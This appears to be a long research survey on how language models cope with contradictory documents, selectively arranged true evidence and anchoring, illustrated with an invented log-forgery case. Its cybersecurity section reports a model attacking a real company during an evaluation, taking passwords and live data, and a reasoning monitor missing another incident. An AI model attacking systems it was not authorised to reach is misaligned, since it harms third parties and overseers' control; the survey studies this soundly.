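When documents contradict each other, a model can fail in three ways. It may not notice the contradiction, it may believe the wrong document, or it may choose one document without telling the reader that another contradicts it. Most experiments measure only one or two of these failures, and a model that does well on one measure can do badly on the others.

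### One login, two times

In an invented case, someone copied confidential files from an employee's workstation at 03:20. The workstation's own log shows a single login that day, at 09:04, but a central server that records every login in the company shows a single login to that workstation at 03:12. The employee administers the workstation and could have edited its log, but has no access to the server. The gap is 5 hours and 52 minutes, so a wrong time zone doesn't explain it.

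An agent asked when the employee logged in could give three kinds of answer.

| Output | What the agent writes | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one | The employee logged in at 09:04 | The employee seems to have arrived after the copying, and the reader never hears of 03:12 |
| Average | The employee logged in at about 06:08 | The reader gets a time that neither log contains |
| Flag | The workstation log gives 09:04 and the server gives 03:12; the employee could have edited the workstation log | The reader knows what to check next |

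At least one of the two logs is wrong, and the midpoint of their times is wrong if either log is right. Averaging makes sense when two clocks are each a few seconds off. Vague wording such as "in the early morning" also hides the conflict, because it can cover both times.

An agent that flags the conflict can still give an answer. Suppose that in cases like this the workstation log is false 20% of the time and the server log 1% of the time, independently. Only the workstation log is false in 0.20 × 0.99 = 19.8% of cases, and only the server log in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. When exactly one log is false, it is therefore the workstation log in 19.8/20.6, or 96%, of cases. A good report would give 03:12 as the likely time, with the reason, and mention 09:04. An agent that silently picked 03:12 would probably have the right time but would omit that someone probably edited a log, which may be the most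 important finding in the case.

### Whether models notice

Two test collections from 2024 showed that models handle contradictions poorly. *ContraDoc* tested whether they could find contradictions within one long document, and *WikiContradict* used real contradictions from Wikipedia. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often ignored the conflicts in *WikiContradict* and gave overconfident answers. It also cites a finding that even unambiguous questions retrieve contradictory documents about a quarter of the time, so conflicts are common even when nobody has planted false evidence.

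Later models do better when they are told to look for contradictions. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, summarise a 2025 study in which the best models found about 60% of the contradictions that researchers had inserted into documents. When the models searched for contradictions already in the documents, only about half of those they reported were real.

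Östling and Kurfalı tested what happens when nobody mentions contradictions. They inserted two sentences into a collection of news articles, each naming a different person as, for example, the original lead singer of an invented band. They asked 12 models for the singer's name. With about 1,000 words of news, the models gave both names in 85 of 28,800 answers, and GPT-5.2 did so in none of its 2,400.

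The prompt told the models to answer with only the full name, which discouraged them from mentioning a conflict. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers, or 37%. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may understate what they can do. But some real tasks come with similarly narrow instructions, such as when an agent fills in a "login time" field on an incident form.

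The models often chose between contradictory sentences for reasons unrelated to which was true. Some of the sentences were in different languages, and when swapping the languages changed the answer, the models consistently rejected the Russian version. They also tended to prefer the sentence in the language of the question.

### Whether they choose the right side

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, built a set of 5,781 cases covering six kinds of conflict, three of which have a single right answer. In the misinformation cases, GPT-5 wrote false evidence in the style of the genuine evidence, including invented experiments. In the cases with conflicting premises, the researchers mostly added statements that disrupted a chain of logical reasoning, or used two medical arguments that led to different diagnoses. The third kind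 contains statements that were true at different times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from five of the seven models tested.

| Model | Misinformation | Conflicting premises | Different times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6 | 42.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0 | 38.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 | 24.8 | 19.5 |

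No model answered more than 44.3% of the questions correctly when the premises conflicted. Some of these logic and medical questions are difficult even without a conflict, so the contradictions did not cause all the errors. The models are also about a year old.

Missing the conflict doesn't seem to be the only cause of these failures. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, whether the model had been given conflicting or consistent evidence. For most kinds of conflict, the classifier ranked a conflicting example above a consistent one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal state therefore contained information about the conflict, though this doesn't prove that the model used it.

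Real documents gave better results in *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025). The paper paired web pages that gave opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, and checked the answers against scientific evidence. Its 920 pairs cover 81 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with different documents in the prompt.

| Model | No document | Correct one | False one | Both, correct first | Both, false first |
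|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3 8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have beaten Llama 3.1 8B when it was given both documents. GPT-4o did much better, but its accuracy depended on which document came first. The models could draw on general medical knowledge as well as the documents, whereas an agent reading two login records has no comparable knowledge to help it. They also had to answer only "yes" or "no", so the test measures how they resolved a conflict, not whether they would have reported it.

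A contradiction doesn't necessarily make a model less confident either. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-4o 200 science questions with different kinds of evidence and had it state its confidence. The "contradictory" evidence was the genuine passage plus reversed versions of half its sentences.

| Evidence | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
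| Genuine | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Incomplete (about half the sentences) | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Contradictory | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting (every sentence reversed) | 87.5% | 67.5% |

GPT-4o was almost as confident with contradictory evidence as with the genuine passage, and on these questions its confidence was largely justified because its accuracy also stayed high. However, the contradictory evidence had two true sentences for every false one, and an investigator can't count on a ratio that favourable. GPT-3.5 did much worse on arithmetic problems when every step of the worked solution was reversed. It got 2.3% right with a stated confidence of 93.1%, compared with 7.8% right and 74.0% confidence when it had no solution to read. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss many contradictions.

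### Whether they tell the reader

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, mention the conflict when a false document contradicts facts they know. Such a conflict should be easier to notice than one between two unfamiliar logs. The study used 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. With a false document in the prompt, only about a third of the multiple-choice answers mentioned a conflict.

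They then put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Nearly all responses flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones, which are the kind a careful forger would write. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and it corrected the error more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it went ahead. Only these two models complied less when the stakes were higher.

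Telling a model to disclose a conflict doesn't always work. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small Qwen model pairs of documents that disagreed and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so in 35.3% of 1,500 cases. They could predict almost perfectly from the model's internal state which document it would follow. Whether it would mention the conflict depended on a different, weaker signal that appeared before the answer began. A model that gets better at choosing between sources may therefore not get better at disclosing conflicts, though larger models may work differently. Models also often fail to mention conflicts between instructions. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it directly, but in 22% when just doing the task.

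A model that mentions a contradiction may still reach an unsafe conclusion. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models additional documents over the course of a conversation, some of them misleading, and then asked for a recommendation on a health, safety, financial or environmental question. Qwen2.5 7B acknowledged contradictions most often, in 51% of cases, but also gave dangerous recommendations most often, in 67%. Mistral 7B acknowledged contradictions in 12% of cases and gave dangerous recommendations in 18%. A prompt that allowed the models to express uncertainty cut Qwen's rate of dangerous recommendations to 35%. With the same prompt, Llama 3 8B acknowledged contradictions in 92% of cases instead of 24%, but its rate of dangerous recommendations rose from 39% to 47%.

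These percentages are rough. The automated judge labeled answers dangerous two to four times as often as people did, and the word "however" accounted for about half of the supposed acknowledgements of a contradiction. But human reviewers confirmed that models often acknowledged a contradiction and still gave dangerous advice.

An agent that leaves a contradiction out of its report does more harm to an investigation than one that reports the contradiction but trusts the wrong document. If an agent writes that the logs disagree and wrongly prefers 09:04, an analyst can see both times and object. But if it writes only that the employee logged in at 09:04, the evidence appears to agree, and the analyst has no reason to open the server log. The harm is greater when a later step reads only a summary, as in the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues. The omitted disagreement may also have been the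 only visible sign of a forgery.

### Several documents from one author

Settling a conflict by choosing the time that most documents support fails when one person wrote several of them, as with the forged maintenance record and its matching staff message. Suppose the employee also edits a calendar, a chat message, a file timestamp and a work diary on the workstation to fit a 09:04 login. Five documents now support 09:04, and only the server log supports 03:12.

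If the employee falsified either all five documents or none, they count as one document, and the server log still has a 96% chance of being right. An investigator who instead treats the five as independent, each with a 20% chance of being false, would give the log only a 9% chance. On that assumption, the probability that all five are false and the log is right is 0.20⁵ × 0.99, or about 0.03%, while the probability that all five are right and the log is wrong is 0.80⁵ × 0.01, or about 0.33%.

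Repeating a claim can mislead models even when the extra documents add no new information. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, with a named source for each table. The models generally favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Prompts alone didn't solve the problem. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference for credible sources.

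To avoid counting one author several times, an agent would need to group documents by who could have written them.

### Methods that help, and what they cost

Models detect conflicts better when they check documents one at a time than when they are asked to read them all and notice any conflict. Liu and colleagues split an answer into short claims and have a model label whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts this way and reported a conflict in 2.3% of the cases that had none. In a sample of 50 errors, 28 were due to mistakes in the test's labels.

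The number of checks grows with the number of claims times the number of documents. An incident report with 10 claims and 200 log records would need 2,000 checks, and comparing every record with every other would need 19,900. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per claim, about a fifth of reports with 10 claims would contain at least one false conflict if the errors are independent.

Prompting takes fewer resources but helped much less. Liu and colleagues asked models for balanced answers to 100 contentious questions. For GPT-5.4 mini, this reduced the share of claims that some documents supported and others contradicted only from 51.3% to 50.4%, and a stronger prompt reduced it to 50.2%. For Qwen3 32B, the stronger prompt raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

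Yang and colleagues recorded a language model's internal states as it read each piece of evidence separately. When the model read all the evidence together, they shifted its state towards the average of those states, so that no single piece dominated. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on misinformation from 27.5% to 35.4%, and on statements from different times from 19.5% to 38.7%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models can't use it.

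An agent with search tools can also investigate both sides of a conflict. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes an agent that had to determine whether someone called Pamela had ever helped a user deal with vendors, using a long record of conversations that contradicted itself. The agent searched for evidence for each answer, checked where each statement came from, and looked for any later reversal. Answering the question took 10 steps, 133 seconds and about 104,000 input tokens. The paper presents this case as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

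In that record, the user had corrected their own earlier statement, so an agent could reasonably rely on the correction. Preferring the later entry would be dangerous with logs, because an intruder could have written it. Comparing records in pairs would also miss a contradiction that only appears when three are combined. For example, suppose there is an employee's login from the office network, a door record showing that the employee had gone home, and a rule that the network can't be reached from outside. Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not.

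## True statements arranged to suggest a false story

Comparing records exposes a deception only if one of the records is false. A person can also mislead using only true statements, by choosing which ones to tell so that the listener draws a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Liverpool, tested whether language models can be misled this way.

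### How the test worked

The researchers used Twitter posts about six events of 2014 and 2015: the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, a hostage siege in a Sydney café, protests in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the Germanwings air crash and a period when Vladimir Putin dropped out of public view. They had 4,950 items labelled as true or as non-rumours, and 1,090 rumours labelled as false or unverified. Each of these rumours became a target, a claim they would try to make the model accept.

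Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini built a feed of short posts for each target, using a procedure the same group introduced in *Lying with Truths* (2026). One copy selected truthful material and drafted a story, another split the story into posts and ordered them, and the third checked the posts against the sources and sent weak drafts back. No post could present the target as an established fact.

Each of 14 models first read the feed without knowing the target, and reported its main conclusion, reasons and confidence. The researchers then showed it the target and asked whether the feed supported that target, true or false. They did this five times for each target with each model.

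### How often models accepted the rumours

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The eight proprietary models accepted 74.4% on average, and the six open-weight models accepted 70.3%.

| Family | Versions, smallest or oldest first | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | nano, mini, full | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B, 7B, 14B | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
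| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |

Larger GPT-4.1 models were harder to mislead, but larger Qwen models were easier. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the table, was the hardest to mislead. Hu and colleagues did not test any of the large models of 2026. The feeds clearly caused the models to accept the rumours. In a separate check, three open models accepted 0% to 5.5% of rumours with an empty feed and 57% to 89% after reading the full feed.

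There seem to be far fewer than 1,090 distinct rumours. The Putin event has 126 targets, which at five runs each would give 630 answers per model. But 10 of the 14 acceptance rates for that event are exact multiples of 1/30, as six rumours with five runs each would produce. The same arithmetic for the other events gives 158 rumours in total, the same number Hu and colleagues count after removing duplicates. The high acceptance rates are still well beyond chance, but the differences between events are less certain.

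Accepting a rumour was also not always a mistake, because some of the rumours were unverified and may have been true. For example, the feed for the rumour that the Ottawa gunman was a convert to Islam mentioned reports of a conversion, which is fairly good evidence for it. The models also could not answer "uncertain". The figures therefore measure how often models treated a suggestion as established, even when it was a reasonable guess.

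### Narrative overfitting

Narrative overfitting is Hu and colleagues' term for the error of inferring a connection between true fragments and then treating it as established. In the Charlie Hebdo case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of the attack and later reported his death. In all five runs, the model in their example accepted that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In the Sydney case, a count of 13 people appeared among posts about hostages, and the model took it as the number of hostages.

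The odds rule shows roughly how far the first inference overreached. If ten people died and each was equally likely to have been the first, the odds for the officer are 1 to 9. If posts like these are also three times as likely if he was the first victim as if he was not, the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. This is still too high if someone picked the posts to suggest the conclusion, because a person with 1,814 items to choose from could probably have found similar ones about another victim.

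On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure reached 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single prompt. Dropping the revisions lowered the rate to 63.5%, and dropping the step that ordered the posts lowered it to 69.7%. The single prompt also used far fewer model calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work into three roles. Still, it suggests that a casual attempt would work much less often.

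The researchers then looked for the most influential posts in 223 feeds already known to have misled another model. They showed six open models each post alone and found the one that most raised the probability of "true". Deleting that post from the feed reversed the model's verdict in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random other post. Adding the same post to ordinary reports about the event had no consistent effect, so its influence depended on the posts around it.

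### More reasoning and more readers

Asking the models to reason step by step did not reduce their acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours. Acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% for DeepSeek-R1 7B. If the set contains about 35 distinct rumours, these increases amount to about six and 12 answers out of 175, too few to show that reasoning made things worse. Both models are small, and DeepSeek-R1 7B already reasons before answering, so the result is weak evidence about larger reasoning models.

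Majority voting among the five runs also failed to correct the error. Acceptance stayed between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model family. Voting helps when each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, and neither condition held here. If each run had independently accepted each rumour with 74% probability, a majority of five would have accepted 89% of the rumours. The actual rates were close to those of single runs, which suggests that a given feed tended to mislead either most runs or few of them. The voters had all read the same evidence, as had the medical agents of Sakib and colleagues.

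A judge model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, saw the original feed and all five reports and accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. It had accepted 76.8% by itself, so a stronger judge might have caught more. The judge model also read the reports' reasons and stated confidence along with the evidence, which may have biased it, as knowing the first examiner's conclusion can bias a fingerprint verifier.

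A model's stated confidence was no warning that it would accept the rumour. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model first reported a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs. This confidence was in the model's own first conclusion, which was not necessarily the rumour.

### Good evidence produces the same response

Hu and colleagues measured how much the posts in a feed differed in their separate effects on the model's answer, and called this response dispersion. Dispersion was higher in misleading feeds than in ordinary reports of the same events, so it looked like a possible way for a defender to recognise a misled model.

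They then built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact and could check whether a set of fragments proved a claim. They used the same three-role procedure to write stories whose conclusions followed from the evidence. The three models tested correctly accepted these conclusions 96% to 100% of the time. Depending on the model, a threshold set on short plain fragments flagged 73% to 100% of the misleading stories, but also 81% to 100% of the properly supported ones. This is because a strong response shows that a post is persuasive, whether it misleads or gives decisive evidence.

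### A monitor for direct support

The researchers therefore built a monitor that ignores the model's response and examines the evidence. Another model labels each post by its relation to the claim: it establishes the claim, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant. The monitor then computes how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

salience = (establishing posts + suggesting posts − opposing posts) / half the number of posts, rounded up

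It limits the result to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. In an invented feed of seven posts about an airport, five describe delays and crowds, one reports a normal departure and one is irrelevant. The salience of "the airport has closed" is (0 + 5 − 1) / 4 = 1, so the alarm goes off. If one of the five were an official closure notice, the alarm would not go off, because that post would establish the claim.

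When the alarm went off, the agent received a warning that the claim lacked direct support and could now answer "uncertain". Four models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims this way. The share of correct decisions rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the feeds used real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced the names with fictional ones and wrote new feeds.

Part of that gain comes from general caution. Since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, an agent that rejected every claim would have been right 66.4% of the time. The monitored agents were right 68.3% to 76.8% of the time with fictional names, and each did worse with real names. The warning also told agents to answer "uncertain" if the claim was only suggested, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the warning from that of the extra option.

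| Type of feed | Feeds with a post that establishes the claim | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour, arranged to persuade | 6.3% | 91.1% |
| True claim, arranged to persuade | 38.8% | Not reported; at most about 61% |
| Ordinary posts in order of time | Not reported | 4.4% |

The low false-alarm rate in the last row comes from feeds that barely promoted the claim. For true claims presented persuasively, the monitor found a directly supporting post in only 38.8% of feeds, so it may have warned against many of these claims. Because the monitor doesn't combine posts, it treats a conclusion that properly follows from two posts together as a mere suggestion. Only eight of the 80 true claims required interpretation, too few to measure how much this matters.

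### True hints in a quiz

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler case, with one true statement instead of a whole feed. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, and checked them against Wikipedia. Each came with a true hint that pointed towards a wrong option. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint describes his marriage to a German student in 1931, which was his second.

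The hint lowered nine models' average accuracy on the English questions from 48.3% to 22.8% and raised how often they chose the hinted option from 22.7% to 67.1%. DeepSeek-V3 chose it 77.4% of the time. GPT-4o seemed the most resistant, but the results list the same two figures for its English answers with hints and its Farsi answers without them, so one pair is probably a copying error.

The prompt introduced the hint as "a piece of information", and the models could reply only with an option number. Many people would assume that a hint offered this way answers the question. The models also knew little about the subject, which probably explains why these results are worse than the 29.3% that Wang and colleagues found for true but inapplicable statements on questions the models could already answer.

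Shafiei and colleagues separately asked the models whether each hint was true. On the English questions, models changed their answer more often when they had been uncertain about the hint (50.4% of cases) than when they had called it true (37.6%). This may be because a model unfamiliar with a topic both doubts a statement about it and has nothing else to rely on.

### A real company taken for a practice target

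A model can make this kind of error even when no one has arranged the facts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the fictional company happened to have the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead and attacked it. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

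In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and to the models' belief that everything they could reach was simulated. In September, it withdrew part of that explanation in a longer assessment. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was an authorised target because its name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The model almost never questioned or tested this assumption.

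Both facts were true, but neither established that the model had permission to attack. At first, being able to reach a machine was some evidence of permission, because only the exercise's own machines should respond on a closed network. Once the model recognised a real company, it had reason to think that the statement about internet access was wrong, so reachability no longer suggested permission. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original instructions had not listed which systems were in scope.

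Another incident in the same review, involving Claude Mythos 5, shows how a story can change the way a model reads individual facts. Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool result alone, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real. An Anthropic monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Hu and colleagues' judge may have been vulnerable to the same error when it read the five reports.

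### From rumours to a timeline of log entries

Some of the Liverpool results depend on the setting. A language model wrote the posts as prose, and prose can hint at a connection through its wording, which is hard to do in a fixed-format log entry. The deceiver also controlled the whole feed, whereas an intruder rarely controls everything an agent reads. Log entries have timestamps, so an error like the one about the first victim is less likely if every relevant event left an entry.

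The effect probably doesn't depend on familiar people and places, because swapping real names for fictional ones in otherwise identical feeds barely changed the answers of three open models. Newly written feeds with fictional names were less persuasive, but their text differed in other ways too.

The same connection is missing from logs, which record what an account did and when, but usually not who was using it or why. Suppose an administrator opens a maintenance ticket for a server at 02:50, the administrator's account logs in at 03:12, and files are copied at 03:20. All three entries are genuine, and together they suggest routine work. They would look the same if an intruder with a stolen password had waited for a maintenance window. If half of all intruders did that, the earlier calculation would apply unchanged, and the probability of intrusion would be 12.2% instead of 1.4%.

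The agent can also create a selective set of true statements itself, much like the feeds in the experiment, if it searches only for entries that mention maintenance.

The direct-support monitor would work poorly here without changes. It would raise an alarm because none of the three entries establishes that the administrator made the login, but it would do the same for a harmless login, because logs almost never state outright which person made a login. It would be more useful for the agent to list each connection it inferred and the record that would confirm it, such as a record of which machine the login came from. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend marking inferred connections separately from reported facts in reports that pass from one agent to another, but they did not test this.

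## First numbers and the order of evidence

The genuine log entries that make a break-in look like routine maintenance reach an investigator one after another, and the first can influence how the investigator judges the rest. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, most closely with numbers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 description of it as making "estimates, which are biased toward the initially presented values". In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

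### The anchoring index

To measure the effect, researchers give one group a low anchor and another group a high one, and compare the estimates:

anchoring index = (estimate with high anchor − estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group sees the number 100 and gives a mean estimate of 180, while the other sees 500 and gives a mean estimate of 300. The index is (300 − 180) / (500 − 100) = 120/400 = 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Some researchers use medians instead of means so that a few wild guesses don't distort the result.

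The index measures how far an anchor moves an estimate, but not whether the estimate should have moved. Any movement is an error when the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune, but some is reasonable when the anchor is a colleague's guess, because the colleague may know something.

### Guesses from strangers

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) used 62 questions from a prediction game that people had played in an earlier study. One asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. Every version of this question gave last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and some versions added another player's prediction of 60°F or 76°F. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each question 30 times.

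GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people, but it varied widely between questions. On the Ottawa question, the two predictions were 16 degrees apart, and the average answers differed by 12.7 degrees for GPT-4 and 15.3 degrees for GPT-4o. On a question about Tesla's share price, the anchors were the previous Tuesday's low and high, which were $17.55 apart, and GPT-4's answers differed by only $4.20. The models relied more on a stranger's guess about the answer itself than on a real price from the week before.

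Lou and Sun then tried five remedies on the 12 questions that came with players' predictions. Four did not reliably help: reasoning step by step, stating general principles first, reflecting on the answer, and an instruction to ignore the prediction. With that instruction, GPT-4o's answers to the Ottawa question were still 15.6 degrees apart.

The fifth remedy was to show GPT-4 both predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, this brought its answer close to the one it gave without any prediction. For Ottawa, it answered 68.5°F. The remedy worked when one prediction was too high and the other too low, so that the errors cancelled out. On another question, GPT-4 answered 234,700 without a prediction, well above that with either prediction alone, and about 453,500 with both. An intruder who plants several records would make them all wrong in the same direction, so collecting more of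 them would not cancel the errors.

### Anchors matter most when the model doesn't know

More recent experiments compare arbitrary numbers with informative ones. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. Jhang presented the same anchors both as the output of a random-number generator and as figures from a reliable source. With the random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices, while the small open model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, so it nearly repeated the number. Part of this difference may come from knowledge of the answers, since GPT-6.1 Sol answered enough questions correctly in a preliminary round that Jhang dropped its anchoring results from the formal tests.

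*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on both known and unknown quantities. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 in every condition. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, compared with about 0.49 in the human study Bose used as a baseline. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study didn't lower the index. Bose points out that using the anchor may be rational for invented quantities, because it was the only information in the prompt.

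A model's susceptibility to anchors may depend on its confidence as well as its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

An investigator's questions are mostly about private events, so they resemble the questions about invented quantities, on which gpt-oss-120b adopted the anchor. For example, if someone plants a note that a server's nightly backup copies about 40,000 files, a theft of 35,000 files may look ordinary. A model that scores well on anchoring tests about well-known facts could still accept the figure of 40,000.

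### Longer reasoning and several estimates

Reasoning models could in principle notice an arbitrary number and discount it. Jhang summarises two 2025 studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no such advantage over ordinary models from the same family. It tested seven models on decision scenarios with and without an irrelevant number, and all seven showed anchoring. On average, the number moved the answer by 16% of the length of the answer scale. This figure is not comparable with the anchoring index, which divides by the distance between the anchors.

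Kraishan also varied how much the models could reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no reasoning tokens to an average of 620 at the highest setting, but it didn't become reliably less susceptible to anchoring or the five other biases tested. The limits had little effect on how much the other reasoning models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, and two open models often exceeded their limits. The experiment therefore doesn't show what several thousand tokens of reasoning about one anchor would do, and it had only five anchoring scenarios.

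Adding a line that told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. The effect shrank by only about a tenth, and with so few scenarios the reduction could be chance (p = 0.057).

Jhang tested whether a model does better if it gives five estimates with weights and the researcher takes their weighted average. This lowered Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338, but raised the index of gpt-oss-120b, which hardly had the problem, from 0.039 to 0.197. The five estimates come from a single answer, so the same anchor can influence all of them.

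### Why order should not matter, and why it does

Anchoring is a kind of order effect, in which the same evidence leads to different conclusions depending on what comes first. Under the odds rule, order makes no difference because the rule only multiplies. Suppose the odds of an intrusion are even, and the investigator finds three independent items. A login from an unfamiliar address is nine times as likely if there was an intrusion, a large file copy is equally likely either way, and a maintenance record is nine times as likely if there was none. The odds become 1 × 9 × 1 × 1/9 = 1, or a probability of 50%, in whatever order the investigator reads the items.

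This assumes that the order carries no information. If an intruder arranged for the maintenance record to come first, its position is also evidence, but the investigator could use it only if they knew about the arrangement.

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn explained why people behave differently in their belief-adjustment model of 1992. A person keeps one current belief and moves it part of the way towards each new item. For estimates, the model can be written as:

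new belief = old belief + w × (value the new item suggests − old belief)

The adjustment weight w is between 0 and 1. Taken alone, the login suggests a 0.9 probability of intrusion, the file copy 0.5 and the maintenance record 0.1. A person who starts from the login and uses w = 0.5 moves from 0.9 to 0.7 after the file copy, and to 0.4 after the maintenance record. In the opposite order, the person's estimate goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6.

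| Adjustment weight | Login first, record last | Record first, login last | Weight of first, second and third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at each step | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| 0.2 at each step | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.20 |
| 1/2, then 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The last item counts most when a person makes large adjustments, and the first counts most when the adjustments are small. Psychologists call these effects recency and primacy. The order stops mattering only if the person adjusts less with each item, by exactly the right amount, which requires remembering how much evidence the current belief already rests on. According to Hogarth and Einhorn, people who judge after every item tend towards recency when the evidence is mixed, while people who judge once, after a short and simple series, tend towards primacy.

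An intruder would therefore want the maintenance record to come first for one kind of reader and last for the other. Unlike the person in this model, a language model usually still has all the earlier items in its input and can weigh them again before answering. But if each step passes only a summary to the next, as in the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, the summary serves as the old belief.

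### Order in a model's input and in a search

Early work on models varied the position of evidence within an otherwise fixed input. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) found that models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than at its beginning or end. In the health experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on which of two conflicting web pages came first.

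Order matters in another way for agents, because what an agent reads first influences what it looks for next. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with ten models and small collections of invented documents. One question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Of 20 short documents, three named the right person, two named someone else and the rest were irrelevant. The first page of search results always contained one document of each kind. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the right or the wrong document came first.

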